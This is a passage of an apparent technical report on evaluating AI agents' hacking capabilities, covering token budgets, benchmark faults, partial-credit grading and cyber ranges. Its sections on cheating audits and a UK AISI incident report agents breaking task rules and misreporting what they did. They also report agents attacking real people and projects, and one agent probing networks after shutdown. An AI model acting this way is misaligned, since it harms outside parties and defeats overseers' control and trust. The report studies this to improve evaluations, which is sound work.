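Changing one setting at a time can also hide how settings affect each other. A limit of 2.5 million tokens was ample with all the tools available, but agents that need many more tokens without Python may run out. If so, the token limit caused part of the small drop in success. The factorial design that Merves and colleagues used could detect this, but it needs many more runs.

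### How the agents failed

UK AISI has pointed out that a success rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. The network's testers therefore searched the transcripts of the baseline runs for signs of trouble, using simple programs and a language model.

The institutes counted an agent as repeating itself if it called the same tool with exactly the same input at least three times in a row. They counted its reasoning as stagnant if the text of a reasoning step was more than 75% similar to that of the previous step, using a measure of how much text two passages share.

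| Behaviour | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an identical action | 28.9% of attempts | 12.4% |
| Stagnant reasoning | 55.3% of attempts | 3.6% |
| Gave up, in failed attempts | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Called a tool that did not exist | 2% of attempts | 33% |

The table helps explain the token figures. E tended to continue with a plan that had already failed, so it often reached the limit without making progress. F tended to give up instead. Asking F to write out its reasoning cut the share of its failed attempts that it abandoned from about 40% to 30–33%, but its success rate did not rise, so persistence alone was apparently not enough to solve the tasks.

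The agent caused most of these failures, but the scaffold may have caused some. In one transcript, the agent said it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. It wrote a call to the give-up tool, then repeated it almost word for word on the next turn. The testers' program recorded this as stagnant reasoning. But if the scaffold failed to recognise the call because its format was slightly wrong, the software was partly responsible for the repetition. A person reading the transcript can notice this, but it doesn't show up in a similarity score.

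Some of the labels were also too broad to explain much. The testers found hallucinations, meaning false or unjustified claims, in about 95% of failed attempts but also in about 48% of successful ones, so a false claim often didn't prevent success. Many failed attempts may contain one because they are several times longer than successful ones.

### Faults in the test

The language model that scanned the InterCode transcripts flagged about half of the runs because the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. Failed internet access appeared in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks (those with an average success rate below 50%) but in very few of the easy ones. Missing programs were about as common as failed internet access and usually occurred in the same tasks, which makes sense because an agent without an internet connection can't download a program it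 lacks.

The association doesn't prove that the lack of internet made these tasks hard. A stuck agent may try to download another tool as a last resort, in which case the difficulty led to the failed download. The testers therefore looked at individual tasks, including task 7, which both models had failed in all ten attempts. The agent needed a file from the internet, but the machine could not find the website's address. The testers could open the file in an ordinary browser, so the problem was with the machine. Inspect Evals leaves out 22 of the original 100 InterCode tasks because they need the internet, including one also numbered 7.

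In task 79, the prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The affected model lost 40 points on that task, but only about half a point on the benchmark average. Its pass@10 score would not have changed if any of the other six attempts succeeded. The fault in task 7 lowers both the average and pass@10 if no agent can get the file, because every attempt then fails.

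The testers also searched all the InterCode transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable". They found that 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's showed signs of a fault in the virtual machine, the simulated computer on which the agent works. If all these attempts would otherwise have succeeded, F's InterCode score would rise from 56.5% to about 74% and E's from 67.5% to about 72%, putting F ahead.

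That is an extreme assumption. The testers thought the affected tasks could be solved in other ways and that more capable models would probably have completed them. The difference between 40% and 13% is also a reason for caution, since both models worked on the same tasks and machines. F probably caused some of the matches itself, for example by starting a program that ran for too long. A keyword search is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but it can't establish the cause of a failure.

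Fixing a fault and rerunning the test measures the fault's effect more directly. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes using the company's transcript analysis software to find packages that agents had tried to use on InterCode but that were missing from the machine. Adding those packages, without changing the model, raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

The same kind of fault may lower another agent's score much less. When Turtayev and colleagues took the extra packages away from their best agent, it solved 78 of 85 tasks instead of 81. It had five attempts per task and a stronger model to write its plan, so it could presumably work around missing packages more often. It also solved three fewer tasks when each command was limited to ten seconds instead of five minutes. A tester therefore can't correct for a fault by adding a fixed number of points to every model's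 score.

UK AISI advises testers to check that success was possible on every task, and to consider excluding tasks where agents repeatedly fail because of the environment. Excluding only the attempts that failed would bias the score upwards, because some successful attempts also ran into faults. A fairer approach would be to identify faulty tasks by running a known solution, rather than by looking at which agents failed, and then repair them or remove them for every model.

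### How far the results extend

The testers found that most settings had no significant effect, but they could easily have missed an effect of a few points, and a difference that small can determine which of two similar models scores higher. They acknowledge that their margins of error were wide even with ten attempts per task, especially when they divided the results by temperature, tools or prompt. They also tried only two alternative prompts and two changes to the tools.

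The two benchmarks were also of limited use for models at this level. E and F scored so low on Cybench that changing a setting could hardly lower their scores further. Scores on InterCode could move more in either direction, but its tasks have been public for years. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it still got nine right. They thought seven of these tasks were simple enough to explain the result, and suspected that the model's training data included at least part of the benchmark. An agent that remembers a flag needs very few tokens, so memorised answers could make a small token budget look sufficient.

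Stronger agents may respond differently to the same settings. They may recover more easily from a missing tool, but they may also make better use of a large budget, so a low limit would hide more of their ability. The network has since completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers the choice of model settings, elicitation, record-keeping and common debugging problems (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Its members plan to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

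## Grading: partial credit, rule-breaking and internet access

A grader that checks only the flag can score an agent too low or too high. It gives zero to an agent that completes almost all of an attack, as o4-mini did on OpenAI's smaller cyber range. It also gives full marks to an agent that gets the flag by a route the tester never intended, as o1-preview did on a broken task in 2024, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*.

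Testers can give partial credit for incomplete attacks and search the transcripts for solutions that break the rules. Both require someone to judge what the agent did during the attempt, so the score also depends on that judgment.

### Partial credit in DeepRed

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark that gives credit for each stage of an attack. The agent uses a Kali Linux machine to attack a second machine over a private network. Its prompt describes an authorised penetration test and gives the target's address and the flag format. The agent writes short Python programs that send commands to the Kali machine, so one step can contain several commands. After each run, the team resets both machines so that nothing carries over to the next.

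The ten tasks come from HackMyVM, a website that offers deliberately vulnerable machines for download. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose tasks of low to moderate difficulty that had recognisable stages and a published solution. In most, the agent has to break into the machine and then gain the rights of "root", the administrator account. The team also collected 20 harder tasks but kept them for later, because no agent had obtained a root flag on the ten easier ones in preliminary tests.

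The team divided each published solution into a sequence of checkpoints that the agent either passes or fails. Each checkpoint is a result, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining administrator rights, and the agent can use any tool to reach it. The agent's score is the share of checkpoints it passes.

Giving partial credit for steps in the published solution works only if that solution covers every reasonable route. Otherwise, an agent that found a different way in could lose points for skipping steps it didn't need. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in the transcripts they marked by hand, but they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route when a task has several.

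### How well the automatic marks agree with people

Marking a transcript by hand took several hours at first and a little under an hour with practice. The team therefore automated the work with two language models, one to summarise the transcript and one to compare the summary with the checkpoints. To test this method, four people marked 60 transcripts, two per transcript, and the team compared their marks with the automatic ones.

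They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.78. The best automatic combination, with Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, reached 0.72 when compared with the people.

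Suppose two markers each pass 20% of the checkpoints. They would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A kappa of 0.72 then means that they agree on 91% of the checkpoints, and 0.78 means 93%. The automatic marks therefore match a person's almost as often as a second person's would. But 0.72 was the best of twelve combinations tried on the same transcripts, so agreement on new transcripts may be a little lower.

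Marking errors matter most for weak agents. In the example, if half the disagreements are undeserved passes, the judge wrongly credits four or five checkpoints in every hundred. For an average agent, undeserved fails would roughly cancel these out. An agent that deserves no credit can only gain from errors, so a score of 5% may reflect little more than marking errors.

The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of judge. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with people less often than they would have by chance. The same model reached a kappa of 0.71 when it judged Gemini's summaries. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that a weak summary can remove or distort the evidence before the judge sees it. But missing evidence alone should push kappa towards zero, so values as low as −0.33 suggest a systematic error, perhaps in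 the software.

### What the ten models achieved

Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task, with a limit of 60 steps per run.

| Model | Average steps | Checkpoints passed | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 57.0 | 35% | 29–44% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 59.9 | 22% | 19–25% |
| Devstral 2512 | 53.2 | 21% | 16–27% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 59.7 | 20% | 19–22% |
| Palmyra X5 | 42.7 | 20% | 14–25% |
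| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.9 | 16% | 13–18% |
| Nova-2 Lite v1 | 55.4 | 13% | 12–16% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 23.1 | 12% | 10–16% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 31.0 | 12% | 10–13% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 43.6 | 5% | 3–10% |

GPT-5.1 Codex Max was clearly the best of the ten models, since the bottom of its range is above the top of every other model's. The next four are too close to rank. The team tested only fairly cheap models, excluding any that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models available in 2026.

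Several models used nearly all their steps, so the cap may have held them back. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed, and others started over several times. A higher cap would probably have helped these agents little. The cap is a greater concern for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which averaged 57 steps and was the model most likely to make good use of more. The team could check whether the cap mattered by plotting each model's checkpoints against the number of steps.

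Other agents stopped too early. Some got into the target as an ordinary user and then looked for the flag without trying to gain root access.

### Does partial credit predict success?

DeepRed's results can't show whether agents with higher partial scores are more likely to complete an attack. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended with a root flag, and the preliminary tests produced none. To find out, a tester would need tasks that only some agents finish.

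There is a mathematical reason to expect a loose connection. Suppose a task has m checkpoints in a fixed order, and qᵢ is the agent's chance of passing checkpoint i once it has passed all the earlier ones. Then

chance of finishing = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

expected score = (q₁ + q₁q₂ + … + q₁q₂…qₘ) / m

Failing any step ends the attack, so every step matters equally for finishing. But the expected score gives more weight to early steps, because the first step affects every term in it and the last step affects only one.

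Partial credit can rank an agent that never completes an attack above one that sometimes does. In a hypothetical task with ten checkpoints, Agent A always passes the first four and never passes the fifth, so it scores 40% and never gets the flag. Agent B has an 80% chance of passing each checkpoint it reaches. It scores only 36% on average, but it gets the flag in 11% of attempts, which gives it a 68% chance of getting the flag at least once in ten attempts.

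The agents in DeepRed seem closer to Agent A. Al-Kaswan and colleagues report that many surveyed the target well but failed at stages that needed longer planning or a change of approach. If so, a higher score may mostly reflect better performance on the easier stages. Cybench's subtask scores showed a similar mismatch between o1-preview and GPT-4o.

Partial credit is useful for comparing agents that would all score zero if only the flag counted. It can also show where agents get stuck, which matters because an attacker with some skill could do the difficult step and leave the rest to the agent. The average score doesn't show this, so reporting how many runs reached each checkpoint and how many of those got past it would be more useful.

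### UK AISI's audit of rule-breaking

Partial credit doesn't help when the agent has the flag but got it by breaking the rules. On 21 July 2026, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an audit of how often models cheat. The audit defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut or other unintended route, whether or not the model intends to deceive. This definition depends heavily on a clear statement of the scope, because the agent is supposed to break into computers, but only the ones the task covers.

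UK AISI used a language model to review the transcripts for cheating. This monitor labelled each run as a whole and each action in it. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had already identified as cheating.

All five models attempted to cheat in some runs, although no prompt had told them to. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in exactly 67 runs. The other counts below are calculated from the percentages.

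| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 37 |

If all the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview only about once in 500 comparisons. The evidence is somewhat weaker if the runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks. The differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. UK AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate, and thinks that developers' training methods substantially affect it.

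UK AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. If it caught four-fifths of all cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate for Mythos Preview would be about 9.8%. False alarms would inflate the reported rates, so they are lower bounds only if few false alarms remain. The monitor may also catch cases more easily in some models than in others, which would distort comparisons between models.

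Asking the models did not reliably reveal cheating. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they reported the action but said it was allowed. UK AISI notes that the models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules, which is plausible where the rules were unclear.

The models' written reasoning was not much better evidence of cheating than their confessions. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model itself determines when to write it. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. A tester who relied on confessions or reasoning would therefore miss many cases that appear in the record of actions.

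### Attempts to cheat and inflated scores

The audit's rates count all cheating attempts, including failed ones, so they don't show how much cheating raises a score. UK AISI says that its staff read the transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully without being caught. The institute can't rule out cases its reviewers didn't recognise.

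In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to US AISI, used an analysis tool to search the center's past transcripts for successful cheating. On Cybench, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the agent found a flag or a published solution online. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% succeeded because the agent crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the grading program counted this as a success.

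A cheating rate of 0.3% hardly affects a benchmark average, but a rate of 4.8% could change which of two similar models ranks higher. If a model succeeded in 30% of its runs, cheating at the higher rate would account for about one success in six. Neither rate applies to other tests, because the opportunity to cheat depends on the task and the agent's access. For example, OpenAI's deep research lost far more of its score on professional tasks when OpenAI removed the attempts that had found hints or answers.

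The CVE-Bench cases also show why a rule-breaking solution can be hard to classify. Crashing a server is a real attack, even if the tester didn't intend it as a solution. But it doesn't show that the agent can exploit the flaw the task was meant to test. Getting the answer from the grading software shows even less about what an agent could do to a real company, whose systems contain no such software. Hamin and Edelman suggest that testers close such loopholes, state the rules in the prompt and agree on what agents may use in each benchmark.

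### One model, three estimates

Once testers have identified cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) published an unusually clear example in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It used software tasks rather than hacking tasks, but the same choice arises in both.

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR uses over 100 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a few minutes to a full day. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

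| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although both come from the same model and transcripts. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its estimated horizon would be below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon would be above 16 hours. If the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50% and the horizon would be about 16 hours.

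Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate its ability, while counting it as success assumes that it could have. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model is no more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve than on tasks it can. Discarding them also left METR without data for several especially informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

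METR didn't consider any of the three time-horizon estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The model's ranking would also have depended on the scoring rule. Transformer notes that under the standard rule, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

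A CTF score is less sensitive to the choice, because a success rate can't change by more than the share of runs that involve cheating. Suppose a model gets the flag in 60% of its runs, and 12.6% of all runs got it by cheating. The score is 60% if those runs count as successes, 47.4% if they count as failures and 54.2% if the tester discards them. This is an extreme case, since many attempts to cheat fail. Still, the 12.6-point spread is larger than the gain from Kali Linux in the study by Merves and colleagues.

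A better option is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. METR suspects that the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might also reduce cheating. If a rerun is too expensive, the tester can report the score under each grading rule to show how much the choice of rule changes it.

### Why testers connect agents to the internet

A real attacker's agent can download tools and look up known flaws, so a test without internet access may underestimate what it could do. But an agent with access can also look up the answers, which is why OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini without browsing. DeepRed lets the agent search the web but removes results that refer to the flag or to known solutions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found no leaked solutions in the transcripts they checked by hand. The filter works only if the Kali machine has no other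 internet connection that the agent could use to get around it.

The agent may also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. An agent with a difficult goal, an open internet connection and some of its safeguards switched off can act on real systems.

In late July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs at UK AISI took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. UK AISI was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges, and had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as an attacker's agent could. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

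Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Many of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. These rates are specific to the test, and UK AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The incident also affected the measurements, because some agents found and used material that agents in earlier runs had left online. Those runs were not independent, although pass@k and the usual margins of error assume that they are. Resetting the machines between runs doesn't prevent this if agents can leave notes elsewhere.

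Several features of the test contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted scope. OpenAI (2026) adds in its own account that nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't use the internet for. In the earlier audit, one of the most persistent attempts to cheat also occurred on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. A broken task can therefore produce a misleading zero, and it may also push a capable agent towards actions that the tester never intended. But the prompt mistake doesn't explain all of the behaviour, because some agents acted in the same way when they had the information they needed.

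### UK AISI's pause and redesign

UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also scanned around 40,000 transcripts from past tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October.

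The institute had made three changes by then. It tightened its controls on internet access, and staff now have to justify connecting a test. Before the incident, access had been standard in its cyber-range tests. It also added monitoring of tests as they run, which can flag or block actions outside the scope. Its general security monitoring had raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Finally, it reviewed the design of its tests and planned extra checks that each task is described correctly and can be solved by the intended route.

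Taking a test offline makes it safer only if the connection is really off. In a separate incident that OpenAI describes, the security company Irregular meant to run its tests without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real website. Anthropic has reported four incidents in tests by one of its partners. In these tests, Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected by mistake. The prompt made the problem worse each time, because an agent that believes it is offline has reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

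Correcting the prompt may not be enough either. In October, UK AISI examined how Mythos 5 behaved when it continued from a summary of its earlier work. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the institute repeatedly edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The experiment covered one model in one situation, but it is a good reason not to rely on instructions to keep an agent within its limits.

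The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. One DeepRed run showed why the shutdown needs testing. The team turned off the target machine, but the agent kept working and began probing other systems on the local network before they stopped it.

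Tighter controls may lower scores if agents can no longer get the tools they need. A well-equipped Kali machine should limit the drop, and testers could also provide local copies of common software. The earlier conditions are hard to repeat safely, so UK AISI could rerun older models under the new controls to keep its results comparable. OpenAI similarly reran older models when it replaced its CTF tasks.

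## Token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's network simulations

UK AISI has measured how far agents get on its cyber ranges with different token budgets. On one range, ten times as many tokens raised the average number of attack steps completed by up to 59%, whereas doubling the token limit barely helped in the joint exercise. From April 2026, the strongest models sometimes finished the whole attack on that range.

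### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

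In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. The designers planted a chain of weaknesses, so a route to the goal always exists. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore limits its conclusions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered.

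UK AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that complete the whole attack. The step count can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is, because the later steps can take longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that completed 22 of the 32 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the estimated 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. On those figures, an expert would average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes on each of the last ten. UK AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

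### Ten times the tokens

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. They found that performance rose log-linearly with the budget, which means that each doubling adds about the same number of steps, however large the budget already is:

average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the seven at 10 million tokens, averaged 9.8 steps. A gain of 59%, the largest in the study, would take it to 15.6 steps at 100 million tokens, which fits the average of 16 that UK AISI later reported for the model. On these figures, b is about 5.8 steps per tenfold increase in tokens, or 1.7 steps per doubling. The model would complete 11.5 steps with 20 million tokens, 13.3 with 40 million and 15 with 80 million, so the number of extra tokens it needs to complete another 1.7 steps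 rises from 10 million for the first doubling to 40 million for the third.

The newer models also did much better on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens averaged about 14 more steps than GPT-4o at 10 million, with roughly eight coming from the change of model and six from the larger budget. A reader who saw only those two results might credit the newer model with all 14.

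This split is approximate because UK AISI ran GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens. If a larger budget would have barely helped GPT-4o, some of the six steps reflect Opus 4.6's greater ability to use the extra tokens.

Folkerts and colleagues point out that an operator needs no particular technical skill to improve results by raising the token budget. UK AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

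Scores showed no plateau up to 100 million tokens, but the straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely because the maximum score is 32 steps. If the trend held up to that maximum, Opus 4.6 would need almost 70 billion tokens to average 32 steps, far more than anyone has tested, and each attempt would cost nearly $60,000.

The upper part of the curves is also based on fewer attempts. For four of the models in its April chart, UK AISI made 10 or 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens, but only five with up to 100 million. With five attempts, one that gets ten steps further than the others raises the average by two steps.

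McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for plateaus in the data on The Last Ones for five models. They measured how much each model gained in the second half of its budget and scaled this to a tenfold increase:

growth = (score at 100 million − score at 50 million) / log₁₀(2)

The score is the percentage of the 32 steps completed, and growth below one percentage point counts as a plateau. Three models were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, but at a high average score.

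This threshold is very low given only five attempts per model. A single extra step in one attempt produces 2.1 points of growth, enough for the model to count as still improving. The three models may therefore have been gaining very little by the end.

On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the seven-model study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three. However, these models were the first to complete any steps reliably.

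### Complete attacks in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Most of that gap comes from the three complete attempts, which contributed 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18.

Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

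UK AISI then received a newer version of the same model. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, it reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

By July, four closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it once. Moonshot AI had announced it would release the model's weights, which would let anyone run and modify it.

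| Model | The Last Ones completed | 95% interval for the success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Not stated |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's true success rate. This report calculates the intervals from the reported counts with the standard exact method, and for 3 successes in 10 the limits are 7% and 65%. An agent with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times, also only 2.5% of the time.

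The rise from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. If both versions had the same success rate and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, a gap of at least three would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. UK AISI would need around 40 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. At Opus 4.6's price, that would cost about $3,400 per version.

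The exact success rate matters less for judging the danger. Even if the true rate were 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of finishing at least once.

UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in these tests. With a much smaller budget, the tests would have recorded no completions. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted attack path, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

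A reader can't tell from the step count why an agent stopped making progress. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. UK AISI cautions that the agent may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or the ability to keep planning and acting over such a long task.

### The cyber time horizon

Two ranges are too few to measure a trend, so UK AISI tracks progress with its suite of shorter tasks, which test single skills such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. It estimated how long each task would take a human expert by timing people on over a third of the tasks and relying on experts' judgment for the rest. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task that it would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

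The agent may use at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Because every model has the same limit, a longer horizon can't be the result of a larger token budget. However, the cost of those tokens varies by model. At the prices UK AISI gives, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The cap also keeps scores low enough to measure. To estimate a horizon, UK AISI fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success p falls as the human time t increases:

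p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

The horizon is the value of t at which p equals 80%. If a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, the curve is almost flat, and a few more successes can move the horizon a long way. For example, three hypothetical models might each solve 95% of one-hour tasks, but 82%, 86% and 89% of eight-hour tasks. Their horizons would be about 10, 18 and 44 hours, even though the first and third would differ by only about two successes in 30 attempts at eight-hour tasks.

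UK AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after UK AISI removed the cap. Both models can therefore do the longest tasks in the suite, but these results don't establish the task length at which their success rates would begin to fall.

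In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Leaving out any single model still gives a later estimate of between 4.1 and 5 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI said in May that it was too early to tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

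The doubling time also depends on the token cap. UK AISI later re-estimated the horizons with 50 million tokens per task. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The 2-hour figure is surprisingly low, given that two models had near-perfect scores on the longest tasks. Those models may have failed some shorter tasks, since the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how difficult agents find it.

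A low token cap makes progress look slower because longer tasks need more tokens. For each task, UK AISI compared the human completion time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. It found that token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1, so a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured performance of newer models the most because they are the ones that could have finished those tasks.

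### Why the joint exercise found so little gain

The joint exercise and UK AISI's later tests used different models, tasks and budget ranges, and possibly different scaffolds.

| | Joint exercise | UK AISI's large-budget tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two fairly weak open models | Older and newer frontier models |
| Tasks | Cybench and InterCode | Private short tasks and The Last Ones |
| Largest budget per attempt | 5 million tokens | 50 million on short tasks, 100 million on the range |

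The narrow range of budgets explains part of the difference. If performance rises log-linearly, doubling the budget gives only 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase. For Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, that is 1.7 steps out of 32, or about five percentage points. A test with wide margins of error could miss a gain that small. But models E and F had mostly stopped improving by 1 million tokens, well before the doubling from 2.5 million to 5 million.

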